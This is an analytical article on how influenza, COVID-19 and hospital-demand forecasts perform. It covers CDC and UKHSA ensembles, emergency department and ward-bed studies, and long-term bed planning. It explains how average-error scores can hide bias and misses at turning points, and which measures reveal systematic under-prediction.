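CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gave an ensemble forecast of 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending 27 December. According to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report*, hospitals reported 33,301, which is 24% above the top of the range. The ensemble correctly predicted a rise but greatly underestimated its size. CDC described the range as likely without giving it a probability, so this miss alone doesn't show that the intervals were too narrow. But a hospital that prepared for the top of the range would still have had too little capacity if local demand followed the national pattern.

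Admissions rose unusually fast. They numbered 9,944 in the week ending 13 December (ContagionLive, 2026) and more than tripled in the next two weeks, doubling about every eight days. A persistence forecast based on the 13 December count would have been 70% too low for 27 December. The ensemble forecast was based on an even earlier count, from the week ending 6 December.

Early reports can also make a surge look smaller than it is. FluSurv-NET, a separate surveillance network covering about 10% of the US population, first reported 8.4 influenza hospitalisations per 100,000 people for the week ending 27 December. By late January, the figure for that week had risen to 12.8, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026). The first figure was about a third too low. National admission counts come from a different system and may need smaller corrections, but forecasters who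 use them also risk relying on early counts that are too low.

The next forecasts were probably too high. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) gave an ensemble forecast of 18,100 to 64,300 admissions for the week ending 24 January and described the trend as stable or uncertain. FluSurv-NET's admission rate had already peaked in the last week of December. By the week ending 24 January, it had fallen to between 3.1 and 4.4 per 100,000 after an allowance for late reports, about a quarter to a third of its peak.

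If national admissions fell in the same proportion from 33,301, they would have been between 8,100 and 11,400, far below the forecast range. This estimate is rough because FluSurv-NET covers only selected counties in 14 states. Even if later reports raised the national peak by half, the estimate would be at most about 17,200, still below the range.

A week later, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026) gave a range of 7,800 to 43,400 for the week ending 31 January. The ensemble's range now included a steep fall, but its upper end was more than five times its lower end. CDC warned in both January forecasts that performance had declined while admissions were increasing. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) again reported lower accuracy during rapid changes that season.

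### Second place and missed turns in 2023–24

A forecast can rank near the top on whole-season scores and still miss the changes that matter most to hospitals. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* compared 28 models with the ensemble and a persistence baseline, ranking them by relative weighted interval score (relative WIS). The ensemble beat every model except UMass-flusion, and it beat the baseline in every state and territory. The baseline beat nine models.

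Influenza admissions began to rise in early November 2023 and peaked nationally in the week ending 30 December. The ensemble's national 50% interval missed both the November rise and the January fall. A well-calibrated 50% interval should miss half the time, so the timing of the misses matters more than their number. In the scored forecasts, the intervals contained the outcome least often for the peak week.

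Average coverage doesn't show that the misses clustered around the turns. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, scored the same ensemble after the first six weeks of the season. The ensemble's national 50% intervals contained 44% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 91%. From these figures alone, a reader would conclude only that the intervals were slightly too narrow.

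CDC's ranking also left out national forecasts because national counts are much larger than state counts. The misses in November and January were in the national forecast, so they didn't directly affect the ensemble's rank. State forecasts probably had some of the same problems, but the ranking combines state forecasts over the whole season.

CDC scored the state forecasts on the logarithmic scale and averaged the scores with a geometric mean, which makes comparisons fairer when teams skip some dates or places. A geometric mean also reduces the influence of a few very bad weeks. Suppose one model has a WIS of 10 in nine weeks and 100 in the tenth, at a turning point, while another scores 14 every week. A hospital worried about the turning point would prefer the second model, but the first has the better geometric mean, 12.6 against 14, despite its worse ordinary average of 19 against 14.

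### Errors by phase in 2024–25

The following winter brought the worst US influenza season in 15 years, according to *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025). Shemetov and Weber belong to Delphi, the forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, whose model CMU-TimeSeries ranked in the top five by both WIS and absolute error. The model did well while admissions rose and fell, but most of its error came at the peak.

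Delphi defined each state's peak as the time between the first and last weeks in which admissions were at least half their maximum. The weeks before were the growth phase, and the weeks after were the decline. The peak lasted from about 4 January to 1 March in a typical state. In a state with two separate waves, the peak includes the dip between them.

Every model's errors were about twice as large at the peak as during growth or decline. Few peak forecasts from any model came close to the actual number of admissions. Most models did slightly better during decline than during growth.

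Part of this difference reflects the larger number of patients, because the scores are on the natural scale. Adjusting for each state's population, as Delphi did in some comparisons, makes large and small states more comparable but doesn't remove the difference between busy and quiet weeks in the same state. The doubling therefore means that forecasts were off by more patients at the peak, but not necessarily by a larger percentage.

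In example forecasts from five places, Delphi found that its models' main error was predicting the downturn far too early. Autoregressive models did this most, but high-ranking models from other teams did it too. A hospital following such a forecast could start closing extra beds while admissions were still rising. The evidence comes from inspecting plots, so it doesn't measure how large the bias was or how often it occurred across all states.

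More complete data would have improved forecasts during the rise. Delphi reran one of its models with final figures instead of the incomplete ones available at the time. The model's influenza scores improved by about 20%, with most of the gain during growth and at the peak and almost none during decline.

Adding an earlier indicator also improved forecasts. Shemetov and Weber tested emergency department visits, Google searches and wastewater measurements in their models, and emergency visits improved the scores most. For COVID-19, the model with emergency visits beat the COVID-19 hub's ensemble and did especially well at the peak. But the comparison was retrospective, and the team had changed its models repeatedly during the season as it learned what worked.

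The same winter's COVID-19 forecasts had a different bias. Many states had only a small wave or none, and the best Delphi models, if anything, predicted a rise too often, as in Texas and California. The group's first submission was much too high because it relied partly on the average of past seasons, and the 2024–25 season started later than those had. These early errors contributed to CMU-TimeSeries's mean WIS of 44.8 for the season, compared with 35.2 for the hub's ensemble, although the model did better in later weeks.

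### Models that overshot the peak

While many influenza models predicted the 2024–25 downturn too early, one predicted that growth would continue for too long. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* tested a method called Hankel dynamic mode decomposition, which splits recent data into patterns and multiplies each by a fixed factor every week:

$$\hat x_{t+h} = \sum_i \lambda_i^{h} v_i$$

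Here, $v_i$ is the current contribution of pattern $i$, $\lambda_i$ is its weekly factor, and $h$ is the number of weeks ahead. If one pattern dominates and its factor is 1.3, the forecast for three weeks ahead is 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the current value. Like other forecasts that extend a trend, this forecast overshoots when growth slows.

In the ten-week example, admissions rise from 190 in week 5 to 240 in week 6, a factor of 1.26. Applying that factor twice more gives a forecast of 383 for week 8, but only 180 patients are admitted that week.

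The real model did well at the beginning and end of the season but predicted far too many patients in the middle. Those errors made it worse than the persistence baseline over the whole season. Its average score reflected the serious failure at the peak but hid the good forecasts during the initial rise. A hospital might have found those early forecasts useful for deciding when to start preparing extra beds, provided it did not also use the model to decide how many beds to open at the peak.

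The researchers then tried a version that looks for similar periods in past seasons and bases its forecast on what happened next. This reduced the overestimation in retrospective tests, but they have not yet shown that it would do so in live forecasting.

### How skipped weeks affect a ranking

A model's rank can also depend on which weeks its team submitted. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes InfluPaint, an AI model that uses a technique from image generation to fill in the future weeks of a flu season. Among FluSight models that submitted at least 70% of weekly forecasts, InfluPaint ranked 24th of 27 by average WIS in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25. It also had the lowest MAE in 2024–25, but ranked 11th by relative WIS.

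A simple average favours a team that skips difficult weeks. Suppose one model has a WIS of 80 in each of 20 ordinary weeks, and its team submits no forecasts for the two weeks around the peak. Its average WIS is 80. A second model scores 75 in each ordinary week and 280 in each of the two peak weeks, for an average of 94. The second model ranks lower even though it scored better in every week that both models forecast.

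Relative WIS can reduce this problem by comparing each model with the baseline on the same dates. It can also reduce the influence of the largest states, which contribute most to an average measured in patients. Either difference could explain why InfluPaint ranked lower on relative WIS. Ranking first by average WIS and MAE is still a major improvement on the previous year, but a hospital would need InfluPaint's scores by phase to know whether it got better at forecasting a surge.

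### Can an ensemble learn to react faster?

CDC's ensemble gives every model the same weight, however well or badly it has been doing. Frutos and colleagues tested ensembles that gave more weight to models with better recent scores. If $r_m$ is the relative WIS of model $m$ over the previous two, four or six weeks, its weight is:

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

The value of $\theta$ determines how strongly the ensemble favours models with good recent scores. With $\theta = 2$, for example, a model with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 1.5 times the weight of one with a score of 1. The researchers chose the $\theta$ that would have worked best in the preceding weeks and capped any model's weight at 0.3. They then combined the weighted forecasts using either the mean or the median, giving six versions each season.

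The table compares the national forecasts, with MAE in weekly admissions. The best version is the one with the lowest WIS.

| Season | Persistence baseline, MAE | CDC ensemble, MAE | Best weighted version, MAE | Which version was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 4,649 | 3,931 | 3,579 | Four-week median |
| 2023–24 | 3,369 | 2,890 | 2,755 | Six-week median |
| 2024–25 | 6,698 | 4,103 | 3,139 | Two-week mean |

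The existing ensemble beat persistence every season. Its advantage was largest in 2024–25, when its MAE was 39% lower than that of persistence. Admissions changed rapidly that season and peaked more than once. Models can therefore add useful information in a volatile season even if they miss the exact turns.

During two periods of growth, in late 2023 and early 2025, the best weighted versions also predicted more admissions than CDC's ensemble and came closer to the actual number. This fits the idea that an equally weighted median predicts too small a rise when admissions are growing. The 2022–23 comparison began too late to test all the versions before the peak.

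But no one could have known in advance which version to use. The six-week median was best in 2023–24 but worse than CDC's ensemble in 2024–25. In 2022–23, every version based on a mean had at least twice the ensemble's WIS. With six versions to choose from, the best may beat the ensemble partly by luck.

Weighting also starts too late to help with the first rise of a season. The models change from year to year, so Frutos and colleagues had to collect new scores each autumn, and their comparison excluded the first six weeks of forecasts. In 2024–25, that meant excluding all forecasts before January. A two-week version could start sooner in practice, but its weights would still be based on only a few scores from a quiet period, which is little evidence of which models would handle the rise best.

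Weighting improved state forecasts less than national ones in 2024–25. The best weighted version reduced the average state WIS by 4% and left the MAE unchanged at 110 admissions, while the best national version reduced WIS by 20%. Most hospitals need local forecasts, so the national improvement overstates what weighting would have done for them. Frutos and colleagues concluded that the equally weighted median may remain the best choice until an alternative performs well more consistently.

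### England's winter of 2024–25

In England, a single agency runs a similar system. Each week, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) combines several of its own models and sends the National Health Service (NHS) a forecast for each of the next 14 days. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) assessed the influenza and COVID-19 forecasts in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. They counted hospital patients with a new positive test as admissions.

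Across the season, the 90% intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes. The influenza ensemble's weighted interval score, adjusted for population, was 58% lower than the average for its component models. But when influenza admissions rose earlier than expected in mid-November, more outcomes fell outside the intervals. Admissions were hardest to predict around the peak in late December.

The worst timing problem came from a planned break in forecasting. UKHSA stopped forecasting over Christmas and New Year, as it had agreed with users, because staff were away and reporting schedules changed. Influenza peaked during the break, so managers had to rely on older forecasts at one of the busiest times of the winter. The break also left these difficult weeks out of the season's average score. The models performed poorly when Kennedy and colleagues later ran them for those weeks.

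UKHSA also forecasts whether admissions will increase, decrease or stay stable. It compares average admissions over the latest seven days with the forecast average two weeks later, and counts a change of at least 20% as an increase or decrease. The table shows how often the direction UKHSA considered most likely was correct. An integrated care board is an NHS body that manages local health services.

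| Area | Influenza | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| England | 63% | 56% |
| Region | 59% | 33% |
| Integrated care board | 51% | 35% |

Random guessing among the three directions would be right a third of the time. The influenza forecasts did clearly better, but still got the national direction wrong more than a third of the time. The regional COVID-19 forecasts did no better than guessing.

COVID-19 admissions changed little that winter, so the ensemble could be close on patient numbers and still get the direction wrong. If admissions now average 100 a day and will average 118 in two weeks, the correct category is "stable". A forecast of 122 is only 4 too high, but it counts as an increase. Some of the worst direction scores came when admissions were stable and the ensemble gave stability a low probability. Many COVID-19 direction errors were therefore false alarms or mistaken forecasts of a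 fall, which did hospitals less harm than a missed surge would have.

Kennedy and colleagues used the ranked probability score to assess the forecast probabilities as well as the most likely direction. Lower scores are better, and confusing an increase with a decrease raises the score more than confusing it with stability. A forecast that gives a 10% chance of a decrease, 20% of stability and 70% of an increase scores 0.05 if admissions increase, 0.25 if they stay stable and 0.65 if they decrease.

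The ensemble's average score was 0.161 for influenza and 0.163 for COVID-19, both better than the average component model. A forecast that gives each direction an equal chance scores 0.11 when admissions are stable and 0.28 when they change. In a season with few large changes, this uninformative forecast could have matched the COVID-19 ensemble.

The influenza results show that a forecast can predict numbers well but direction less well. Kennedy and colleagues compared the ensemble UKHSA had used with every possible combination of three models. On average, UKHSA's national influenza forecasts were 47% better than these combinations by WIS, but its influenza forecasts were 22% worse by direction score. Anyone choosing the ensemble by WIS alone would have missed this weakness. The alternatives used settings chosen at the end of the season and slightly corrected data. These advantages may explain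 part of the gap in direction, but they make the ensemble's lead on numbers more impressive.

Different models were useful in different phases. A cubic regression model, which tends to continue exponential growth or decline, made reasonable influenza forecasts before and after the peak but poor ones around it. Models that forecast little change did well at the peak, when admissions were briefly almost flat. In earlier research on influenza admissions in England, errors also varied by phase. ARIMA and Prophet, two widely used statistical methods, forecast too low during growth and too high from the peak onwards.

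UKHSA's users disagreed about which measure mattered most. A hospital manager arranging beds needs to know how many patients there will be in the local area, while a national official may mainly want to know whether the epidemic is growing. Correctly predicting an increase of at least 20% helps the manager only if the forecast also gives a good idea of how large the increase will be.

### Seasonal outlooks

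Before each winter, CDC also publishes an outlook for the whole respiratory season. These outlooks describe what could happen under different assumptions, so they should not be judged as forecasts of a particular week. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* concludes that the agency's August 2024 scenarios gave decision-makers useful ranges.

An outlook for all respiratory viruses together can look accurate because errors for individual viruses cancel. Suppose planners expect influenza and COVID-19 each to cause 10 admissions per 100,000 people in the peak week, but influenza causes 15 and COVID-19 causes 5. The total is as expected, even though the figure for each virus was off by 5. Errors could have cancelled in this way in the winter of 2024–25, when there were exceptionally high influenza admissions and little COVID-19 in many states. A combined figure may be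 enough for planning total beds, but hospitals also need to know which virus to expect, because the age of patients and the need for isolation differ.

### Forecasts during the pandemic

COVID-19 forecasters had the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the US COVID-19 hub, the share of reported case counts that fell within the 95% intervals dropped below 50% during growth phases. These results are for cases, so they don't measure how well the hub forecast hospital demand.

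Weighting models by their recent accuracy also gave mixed results in that hub. Frutos and colleagues recount that weighted ensembles did well for deaths, where the same models tended to stay accurate, but less well for cases, where the best models changed from week to week. Influenza admissions seem to be more like cases, so the models that did best in recent weeks may be the wrong ones to rely on when a new phase begins.

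## Do emergency department and bed forecasts show the same failures?

Forecasts for single hospitals share some weaknesses with the hubs' epidemic forecasts. Where researchers have looked beyond average error, they have found larger errors at the busiest times, prediction intervals for ward beds that were too narrow, and late reactions to sudden changes. But many studies report little more than the average size of the errors, so it is hard to tell how common these failures are. Routine demand varies with the time of day and the calendar in regular ways, which makes it easier to forecast than an epidemic and makes average error a better guide to the quality of the forecasts.

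### What emergency department studies report

*Forecasting Mortality Associated Emergency Department Crowding with LightGBM and Time Series Data* reports that researchers have forecast emergency department demand since 1981 and have published over 100 articles about it. They usually judge their models by the size of the errors. In *Predicting hospital emergency department visits accurately*, Silva reviewed seven studies of daily visits, which measured accuracy with MAPE and a related measure, RMAE. All the models had errors below 10%. But a model that always forecasts 15 visits too few for a department with 200 a day also meets that standard, with an error of 7.5%.

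Some tests are too short to include a surge. *Dynamics and Forecasting of Emergency Department Presentations* uses RMSE and MAPE, and its overall scores cover only April 2026. A model can do well in that month and still fail the following winter. *A systematic review of the modelling of patient arrivals in emergency departments* covers 35 papers but leaves out those that forecast admissions from arrivals, so it doesn't show how errors in arrival forecasts carry over to forecasts of admissions and bed demand.

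A few studies address questions closer to what a hospital needs to know. Huang and colleagues measured each model's average error and how much its accuracy varied from week to week. *Enhancing Emergency Department Management* is about predicting whether a surge will last, and its test period, 2020 to 2022, includes the pandemic.

*On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* examines whether models of emergency admissions predict changes over three and seven days. The leading models have nearly the same mean absolute error (MAE), at 3.20 for the best two and 3.24 for one of the benchmarks. The share of increases among the predicted and observed changes varies more, from 39% to 63%. If demand is stable, it should rise about as often as it falls, so a share far from half may mean that a model's forecasts tend to be too low or too high.

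### The busiest hours in one waiting room

*An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Vural, Ozaydin and colleagues, 2025) reports errors at crowded times separately. The researchers forecast the number of people in the waiting room six hours ahead at a university hospital in the southeastern United States. On average 18 people were waiting, and the highest hourly count was 59. The researchers tried 11 machine-learning methods with 16 combinations of data, including past counts, the number of inpatients, the weather, holidays and local football games.

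The model with the lowest average error was a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Its MAE was 4.19 patients over all hours, 6.31 when at least 28 people were waiting, 10.45 at 38 or more, and 16.16 at 48 or more. A version that used 48 hours of past data had a higher overall error but did better at all three crowded levels, with an MAE of 15.59 at 48 or more. Choosing by average error therefore meant losing a little accuracy when the department was most crowded.

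Most of the error in these hours almost certainly came from forecasts that were too low, although Vural and colleagues do not report the direction of the errors. With 50 people waiting, a forecast that was off by 16 would be either 34 or 66, and 66 is more than the highest count in the data.

This doesn't prove that the model was biased. If an analyst picks out hours because they turned out to be very busy, any imperfect forecast will look too low. Suppose a model's forecasts are unbiased and explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in demand. If forecasts and demand are also related in a straight line, the average forecast for times when demand turns out to be $A$ is:

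$$\bar F = \mu + R^2\,(A-\mu)$$

Here, $\mu$ is average demand, which was 18, and the transformer had an $R^2$ of 0.56. For hours with 50 people waiting, the formula gives 18 + 0.56 × (50 − 18) = 36, which is 14 too low. Limited information could therefore explain most of the average miss of 16. Raising every forecast by 14 would correct the forecasts for the busiest hours but make those for ordinary hours far too high.

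When crowding reaches set levels, managers follow the hospital's full capacity protocol, which includes steps such as opening treatment spaces in hallways and calling in staff. If managers started preparing only when the forecast reached 40 people, a forecast of 36 would leave the hospital unprepared for 50.

The MAE of 4.19 is for fairly normal times, because the researchers left out January 2020 to May 2021. When they included those months, the MAE rose to 4.82. They did not test a persistence forecast, which repeats the current count, so their results do not show how much the transformer improved on one.

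A second set of forecasts, for the average number of people waiting over the next 24 hours, had an MAE of only 2.00, partly because averaging over a day smooths the peaks. Daily averages never exceeded 35, while hourly counts reached 59. A manager could get an accurate daily forecast and still have far too few staff in the evening.

### Low forecasts on Dutch COVID-19 wards

*Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units* (Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2021) reports bias, average error and interval coverage together for forecasts of how many beds COVID-19 patients would occupy at four Dutch hospitals, up to five days ahead. The model fits an S-shaped curve to past admissions and extends it to predict new ones. It then uses the stays recorded so far to simulate how long patients will stay and whether they will move between the ward and intensive care. The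 researchers compared it with a moving average, which uses mean occupancy over the past week as the forecast.

The table shows the results for ordinary wards five days ahead. A negative bias means under-prediction.

| Hospital | Model, bias | Model, MAE | Coverage of 95% intervals | Moving average, bias | Moving average, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden University Medical Centre | −1.47 | 1.96 | 65% | +0.98 | 2.14 |
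| HagaZiekenhuis | −3.03 | 4.25 | 58% | +2.54 | 4.26 |
| Rijnstate | −3.30 | 6.93 | 72% | +5.09 | 6.55 |
| Elisabeth-TweeSteden | +0.65 | 6.10 | 72% | +5.17 | 5.73 |

At HagaZiekenhuis, the model and the moving average had nearly identical MAEs, but the model's forecasts were 3 patients too low on average and the moving average's were 2.5 too high. A manager who saw only the MAE would think the choice between them made no difference.

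The test ran until July 2020 and mostly covered the decline of the first wave. A moving average is too high while demand falls. The model may have been too low at three hospitals because its curve flattens as a wave ends and can't rise again. In mid-May, occupancy at Leiden suddenly began to rise after falling, and the five-day forecasts took five days to reflect the change. Baas and colleagues don't break the bias down by phase, so the figures are not evidence that the model under-predicts during a surge.

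The ward intervals were much too narrow. The researchers think this is because they treated the estimated admission rates and lengths of stay as certain. In intensive care, where numbers were smaller, the 95% intervals for forecasts five days ahead contained 90% to 97% of outcomes.

Baas and colleagues consider the highest occupancy over the next three days the most valuable forecast for a hospital, because it helps managers decide whether they can accept more patients. They describe these forecasts as very close to the actual values, and on the wards they were off by an average of 1.3 to 4.0 patients. But the 95% intervals contained only 19% to 40% of the ward maximums. A hospital could reasonably have used the central forecast, but should not have used the upper limit as a safe number of beds.

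### Turning a regional forecast into a hospital forecast

Many epidemic forecasts cover a whole region, so a hospital has to estimate its own share. *The Development and Deployment of a Model for Hospital-level…* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents DICE, a method for a large academic hospital in California. DICE divides the hospital's past COVID-19 patient count by the county's to get the share, then multiplies the county forecast by that share. If the forecast is 500 patients and the hospital usually has 5% of them, it should expect 25. Even if both figures are right, the actual number will vary by chance, with a 95% interval of 16 to 35 under a Poisson distribution.

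A bias in the county forecast carries over into the hospital forecast. If the county forecast of 500 is 20% too low, the county will have 625 patients and the hospital should expect about 31, with an interval of 21 to 43. One version of DICE corrects for this by estimating the average ratio of actual to forecast numbers, which is 1.25 in this example. Because it averages the ratio over the whole record, it would be slow to adjust if the county forecast was too low during growth and too high during decline.

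Yang and colleagues tested the method by forecasting each Monday's bed count a week ahead. On ordinary wards, the simplest 95% intervals contained the actual count in 70% of weeks. Allowing for uncertainty in the hospital's share raised that to 90%. In intensive care, the intervals contained the actual count every week.

Correcting for bias did not change the coverage of the 95% intervals. With 90% intervals that allowed for an uncertain share, it raised ward coverage from 60% to 90%. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests a test of about ten weeks, so the corrected intervals may have covered the count in only three more weeks. The researchers do not report whether the missed counts were above or below the intervals.

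Managers wanted two weeks' notice if they might have to cancel planned admissions, so they asked the researchers to alert them when the upper limit of the forecast passed a set number of patients. The limit never passed that number, and the managers were right to cancel nothing, because the hospital had enough room. But a wave that stayed within capacity can't show whether DICE would have warned them of a larger one. The forecasts they received also came from the version that assumes the county forecast is perfect.

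### An upper limit compared with staff's own plans

In Vancouver, researchers compared forecasts with the number of beds that staff had set aside for patients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19. At St. Paul's Hospital, which has 446 beds, the number set aside differed from the number needed by an average of 9.8 beds between September 2020 and June 2021. The upper limit of the 95% interval for forecasts made one day ahead differed from the number needed by an average of 5.0 beds.

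Staff had generally planned far more beds than patients needed, so most of the improvement probably came from having fewer empty beds. MAE gives an empty bed the same weight as a missing one, although staff had good reason to prefer the empty bed. The comparison also favours the forecast because the forecast changed every day, while staff adjusted the wards about once every five days, since each change could involve moving partitions and reassigning nurses.

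The upper limit of the five-day-ahead forecasts would generally have been high enough, except during a period of extreme demand in January 2021. The forecasts at St. Paul's also tended to lag when the number of patients changed by more than 10 in five days.

At Vancouver General, with 926 beds, the forecasts reacted faster when the researchers added new cases reported in the region 18 days earlier. In weekly forecasts for a particularly volatile ten-week period, the 95% intervals contained all ten bed counts with the case data and nine without it. The case data helped less at St. Paul's, perhaps because patient numbers at a smaller hospital follow the regional epidemic less closely.

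*Evaluation of a pragmatic approach to predicting COVID-19-positive hospital bed occupancy* (Lovett, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea in north-west London. Its method was a linear regression on earlier, smoothed case counts, simple enough for ordinary health service teams to run. Such models can fail when the relationship between cases and admissions shifts, as it did in Massachusetts and California.

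### What studies and hospitals disclose

Even these more detailed studies each leave out something that managers would need to judge the forecasts.

| Study | Average size of errors | Bias | Interval coverage | Errors at the busiest or most volatile times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vural and colleagues, waiting room | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Baas and colleagues, four Dutch hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
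| Yang and colleagues, Californian hospital | No | No | Yes | No |
| Vancouver wards | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Announcements about systems in use can give much less information. In a press release, the King Faisal Specialist Hospital and Research Centre in Riyadh (KFSH, 2026) claims that it now uses AI to forecast emergency demand 24 hours ahead instead of 12, and reports that the time from arrival to seeing a doctor has fallen by about 42%. It gives no forecast error, bias, interval coverage or number of missed surges.

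According to KFSH, the median wait for a ward bed fell from over 13 hours in 2023 to 3.2 hours by mid-2025, but the hospital doesn't say when the longer forecasts began. Without a comparison group, the drop can't be credited to the forecasts. A central team at the hospital also coordinates patient flow and has stepped in more than 300,000 times to monitor or support the emergency department. NHS England's claim that its national tool is about twice as accurate as an unnamed baseline is just as hard to assess.

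### When average error is good enough

Average error is more informative about routine demand than about epidemic waves because routine turning points come often and at known times. If Mondays are busier than Sundays, a year of test data contains 52 such rises, and a model that missed them would have a poor MAE. A major epidemic wave may start only once a year, so missing its start affects the score much less.

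Routine demand can also be stable enough to forecast months ahead. In *Forecasting hospital bed occupancy*, the average error changed little between horizons of 30 and 180 days. The prediction intervals contained 80% to 84% of outcomes, which is about right if they were 80% intervals, the default in the Prophet software used for the forecasts.

If errors are unbiased, follow a normal distribution and have about the same spread every day, a manager can work out the safety margin from the MAE. The standard deviation is then 1.25 times the MAE. To plan for the 0.75 quantile of demand, the manager adds 0.674 × 1.25 = 0.84 times the MAE to the forecast. For the 0.9 quantile, the manager adds 1.6 times the MAE. In the emergency department that Huang and colleagues studied, the MAE was 9.6 patients a day, which gives margins of about 8 and 15 patients.

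A small bias does little harm in these conditions. If that department's forecasts were 2 patients too low on average, planning for the 0.75 quantile would leave it short on 31% of days instead of 25%. A manager would hardly notice the difference because the number of patients normally varies by about 12 from day to day.

Forecast errors are often larger at some times than others. In the waiting room Vural and colleagues studied, the mean absolute error (MAE) ranged from 2.45 patients at 11 p.m. to 5.45 at 8 p.m. A single margin based on the overall MAE would be too large at 11 p.m. and too small at 8 p.m. Bias can also vary by time and cancel out over a week, so managers should check it by weekday and hour as well as overall.

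### Hospital beds planned years ahead

A hospital that forecasts arrivals every day can detect and correct a steady bias, often within weeks or months. When it plans a new building, it makes a single forecast and may not learn for a decade how wrong it was, by which time correcting the error can mean building another ward.

The author of *Addressing the Knowledge Deficit in Hospital Bed Planning* began planning beds for the English NHS in the early 1990s and describes the method that colleagues then considered correct. Planners multiplied the current admission rate for each age group by its expected future population, then multiplied the resulting admissions by the expected length of stay. Finally, they added a margin so that some beds would be free:

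$$\text{beds} = \frac{\text{admissions per year} \times \text{average stay in days}}{365 \times \text{target occupancy}}$$

Suppose planners expect 60,000 admissions a year. The number of beds then depends heavily on the other two assumptions.

| Assumed average stay | Beds at 85% occupancy | Beds at 95% occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 967 | 865 |
| 4.5 days | 870 | 779 |

If planners assume both shorter stays and fuller wards, they plan for 188 fewer beds, a cut of nearly a fifth. But if patients still stay for five days, they will need 822 beds on an average day and the hospital will have 779, leaving it 43 beds short even without a winter surge.

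A small error in the growth rate also compounds. If planners expect admissions to grow by 1% a year but the actual growth is 2%, the forecast will be 14% too low after 15 years. The age-based method can cause this error because it allows for an ageing population but assumes people of each age will go into hospital as often as they do now.

These errors may not cancel out when a government plans many hospitals. If the plans for ten hospitals all assume the same reduction in length of stay and it doesn't happen, all ten will be too small. Averaging errors across plans reduces the effect of chance differences between hospitals, but it doesn't reduce a mistake that all the plans share.

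*Addressing the Knowledge Deficit in Hospital Bed Planning* comes from a researcher who spent 30 years looking for more reliable methods. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* describes one, which compares beds per 1,000 deaths in places with similar death rates. The death rate stands in for the age of the population, and planners can adjust for deprivation. The comparison can show that a plan is out of line with other places, but not whether those places have enough beds.

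Planners can still look for bias by comparing each assumption in earlier plans with what happened. If stays shortened more slowly than planners assumed in most past plans, the next plan probably needs more beds than its formula gives.

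## Which measures reveal a systematic bias?

Planners can check daily and weekly forecasts against outcomes, which gives them far more errors to learn from than checking old building plans does. The simplest measures of bias need only one forecast number for each date. With quantile forecasts, a hospital can also check whether the upper quantiles, which it may use to set staffing, are too low.

### Measures for a single-number forecast

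The mean error gives the average shortfall or excess in patients. One extreme error in the opposite direction can cancel out a steady bias. For example, if a forecast is 5 patients too low in each of nine weeks and 45 too high in the tenth, the mean error is zero.

The formula for the mean percentage error (MPE) is:

$$\mathrm{MPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \frac{F_t-A_t}{A_t}$$

Percentage errors make hospitals of different sizes comparable, but low counts distort their average. Suppose a small unit admits 2 patients one week and 10 the next, and the forecast is 6 both times. The errors are +4 and −4, so the mean error is zero. The percentage errors are +200% and −40%, so the mean percentage error (MPE) is +80%. This distortion may partly explain the high MPEs in Pennsylvania's low-volume counties. Dividing total error by total demand avoids the problem and gives 0% here. Unlike the MPE, it also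 works when demand is zero on some dates.

Another check is the share of outcomes above the forecast:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum \mathbf{1}(A_t > F_t)$$

$\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If the forecast is a median, demand should exceed it in about half of the weeks. For the forecast that was 5 too low in nine weeks out of ten, the share is 90%, which reveals a bias that the mean error hid. But the share ignores the size of the errors, and it can mislead if the forecast is a mean. When 40, 60 and 130 admissions are equally likely, demand exceeds the mean of 76.7 only a third of the time, even though a forecast of 76.7 is unbiased.

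The tracking signal is meant for continuous monitoring. It divides the cumulative error by the mean absolute deviation, which is the MAE so far:

$$\mathrm{TS}_n = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lvert e_t\rvert}$$

Arkieva's *Forecast Performance*, a help page for planning software, lists ±2 and ±4 as the most common alarm limits for the tracking signal. If every error so far has had the same sign, the size of the signal equals the number of dates, so five under-predictions in a row from the start bring it to −5, past the −4 limit.

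The table shows these measures for the ten weeks of admissions. A week in which the forecast was exactly right counts as half above and half below in the share.

| | Persistence | Always 27 too low | Always 27 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | −1 | −27 | +27 |
| MPE | +1.1% | −19.5% | +19.5% |
| Share of outcomes above the forecast | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking signal after week 10 | −0.4 | −10 | +10 |
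| Tracking signal after week 6 | −6 | −6 | +6 |

After ten weeks, the persistence forecast looks almost unbiased on every measure. But at the end of week 6, its tracking signal matched that of the forecast that was always too low. A hospital that updated the signal every week would have seen it fall below −4 in week 5, just before the peak.

The cumulative sum also produces false alarms. If errors are unbiased, independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the signal is about $1.25\sqrt{n}$. After 10 dates it is 4, so there is a 30% chance that the signal is outside ±4. After 40 dates the chance is about 60%. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) warns that the usual limits can give false-alarm rates quite different from the advertised ones, and finds that a signal based on smoothed errors works substantially better:

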